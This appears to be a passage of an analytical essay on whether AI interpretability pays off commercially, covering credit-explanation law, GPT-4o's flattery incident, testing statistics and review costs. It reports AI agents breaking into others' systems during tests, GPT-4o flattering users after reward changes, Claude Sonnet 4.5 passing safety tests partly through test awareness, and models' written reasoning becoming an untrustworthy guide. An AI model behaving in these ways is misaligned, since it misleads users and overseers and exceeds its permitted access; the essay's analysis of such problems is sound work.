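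The sources are anonymous, and worried employees may be more willing than others to talk to reporters. Their concern is understandable, because earlier in the year agents from several laboratories had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after its researchers raised safety concerns. Two of the leading companies have therefore given up sales, at least temporarily, because they could not control a model well enough.

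### Lending and the duty to explain

The airline tests give some support to Amodei's point that the risk of mistakes keeps AI out of high-stakes finance, since wrong charges and refunds were every model's most common violation. His claim that opacity is "literally a legal blocker" in mortgage lending is too strong. The law limits decisions that a lender can't explain, but a lender can often explain a decision without understanding every part of the network behind it.

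In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a rejected applicant to the specific reasons for the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender must give the principal reasons and can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. According to the official commentary, the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, but the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

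The commentary even allows a lender to compare a rejected applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who just qualified, and to report the largest shortfalls as the reasons for rejection. Suppose those who just qualified averaged 40 points for payment history and 30 for income, and the rejected applicant received 15 and 28. The shortfalls are 25 and 2, so payment history is the main reason.

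A language model that reads a whole application and answers yes or no has no such points to compare. The lender can get around this by using the model only to extract income, debts and missed payments from the documents. Staff or software then check those facts, and an ordinary scoring formula makes the decision and supplies the reasons. This arrangement gives up any accuracy the language model might have gained from information beyond the listed factors, and interpretability would have to recover enough of that accuracy to justify its cost.

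European law requires somewhat more. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain fully automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice applied this right to the case of a woman in Austria after a mobile phone company refused her a contract following an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. It said a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be.

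The EU's AI Act classifies most credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. It gives people a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Most of the Act's high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in late 2025 to delay them.

A list of active neurons would fail the Austrian test for the same reason as a formula. Mechanistic findings could still help a lender check whether its stated reasons are true. Suppose a lender tells a rejected applicant that the reason was a short employment history, but the model's activations suggest that the applicant's postcode decided the outcome. The lender would have given a false reason, and perhaps discriminated illegally, since postcodes can stand in for race. But it could discover the same thing by changing the postcode and running the application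 again to see whether the decision changed. The court's remark about different data suggests this kind of test, which needs access only to the model's inputs and outputs.

Interpretability has more to offer when the deciding factor is hard to isolate in the input, such as the style of a long letter, which an engineer can't delete as easily as a postcode. Even then, the lender needs evidence that a short explanation in plain language is accurate, rather than a full account of the network for the applicant. Mechanistic findings could provide that evidence, but they would compete with rewritten letters, simpler models and human underwriters.

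### GPT-4o's flattery and other faults

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed their ideas so excessively that the company withdrew it within days. Potts regards this as a real fault that arose on its own, unlike the artificial ones researchers often study. People noticed it from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI's staff found the causes through informal analysis. They fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation. As far as the public knows, nobody traced a circuit or attributed the fault to particular activations.

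Potts defends interpretability, but he wrote in August 2025 that he still had no success story in safety to point to, and that safety had improved mostly through behavioural tests, adjustments to training and sound software design.

The case supports behavioural testing less than it first appears to. OpenAI explained afterwards that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the rewards that had limited flattery. Its tests before launch did not measure flattery, and it released the update even though some testers felt that something was wrong. A forecast of side effects like the one Goodfire made for Olmo 3 might have given OpenAI a warning, but a few hundred test questions about bad business plans might have done the same at much lower cost.

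Olmo 3's compliance with harmful requests is the best comparable case in which examining the model's internals did help. That fault also arose naturally, and Goodfire's diagnosis pointed to training data that the developers could change.

When Anthropic challenged teams to find a planted fault, interpretability tools also helped some of them find it. This problem was easier than GPT-4o's in one respect, because the investigators knew there was something to find.

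The most persuasive case for interpretability is Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose perfect results in safety tests depended partly on its awareness of being tested. More behavioural tests of the same kind would have given more false reassurance. OpenAI did not need interpretability to detect GPT-4o's flattery, because it was obvious to anyone who used the model.

### Cheaper ways to make models reliable

A customer who wants fewer failures can often buy a better model and leave the supplier to pay for the research. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models broke rules much less often and that their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rates. They suggest that developers had deliberately trained for both. Developers can also try training for consistency, which has improved little so far.

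Testing can also set limits on errors, though Amodei treats opacity as preventing this. If a model fails at a rate *ε*, it passes *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *ε*)ⁿ, or roughly *e*^(−*εn*), which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*ε*. A company that runs 3,000 tests without a failure can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. At $1 a test, this costs $3,000, and a limit of one in 100,000 costs $300,000. The limit holds only if the tests resemble real use, and it offers little assurance against an attacker who searches for the one case in a million that makes the model fail.

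When a computer can check the result, even an unreliable model may be good enough. An agent that completes a task 80% of the time has a 99.2% chance (1 − 0.2³) of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts, and the checker can identify the successful one. Inconsistency, which Rabanser and colleagues count as a fault, helps here, because retrying would not help an agent that failed the same way every time. This approach suits programming and mathematics but mostly doesn't suit legal advice, because no program can check whether the advice was good.

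The remaining common remedy is human review, and its price shows what a better detector would be worth. Suppose an insurer uses AI to settle small claims. Each claim costs $0.50 to process, and the AI gets 5% of them wrong. An undetected error costs $200. A human check costs $5 and always finds the error.

| Policy | Average cost per claim |
|---|---|
| No review | $10.50 |
| Review every claim | $5.50 |
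| Review a random 10% | $10.00 |
| Review the 10% that a detector flags, if they include 90% of the errors | $2.00 |
| Review the 10% that a detector flags, if they include 56% of the errors | $5.40 |

Compared with reviewing every claim, an excellent detector saves the insurer $3.50 a claim and a mediocre one saves ten cents. The 56% in the last row is the share of false statements that Goodfire's probes caught in their test on Gemma, though nobody knows whether they would do as well on insurance.

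The obvious free alternative is to ask the AI how confident it is and review the doubtful cases. But on the Princeton tasks, the most accurate agent's confidence hardly distinguished its successes from its failures, so this would be little better than choosing cases to review at random. Probes could therefore be useful here. Prasad and colleagues found that Gemma's activations held information about good answers that its own grades did not reflect. A probe that found such information in agents could make it practical to let them work unsupervised. It would have to outperform both a second model that reads the agent's output and a small classifier trained on past errors.

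### Failures too rare or too well hidden to test

Statistical testing becomes impractical when the acceptable failure rate is extremely low. Rabanser and colleagues cite the American aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the 3/*ε* rule, showing that an aircraft meets this target would take about three billion hours of testing without a catastrophe, or more than 300,000 years for a single aircraft. Engineers instead rely on knowing how each part works, how it can fail and what would happen if it did. American nuclear regulators similarly model thousands of possible failures in a reactor.

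Customers with requirements of this kind are the strongest commercial reason to want a mechanistic understanding of AI, because neither more tests nor a slightly better model would satisfy them. Current interpretability methods wouldn't either, because a disaster could begin in the neurons that researchers still can't explain.

Deception causes a similar problem even when failure rates are much higher. If the reports about internal models at Anthropic and OpenAI are right, a model's written reasoning is becoming a less trustworthy guide to what it will do. Potts expects behavioural tests to fail as the stakes rise and situations become more adversarial. He would have large teams of people and AI systems probe for weaknesses in the near term, and invest seriously in interpretability for when those tests stop working.

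Amodei is more optimistic about how soon the investment will pay. In 2025 he set Anthropic the goal of interpretability that can "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) he still lists the ability to look inside a model among the things that determine whether its developers keep control of it. A tool that detected most problems would be valuable to Anthropic, which could fix them before release, but it would not be enough for a customer that needs a guarantee, because the customer could not know what the tool had missed.
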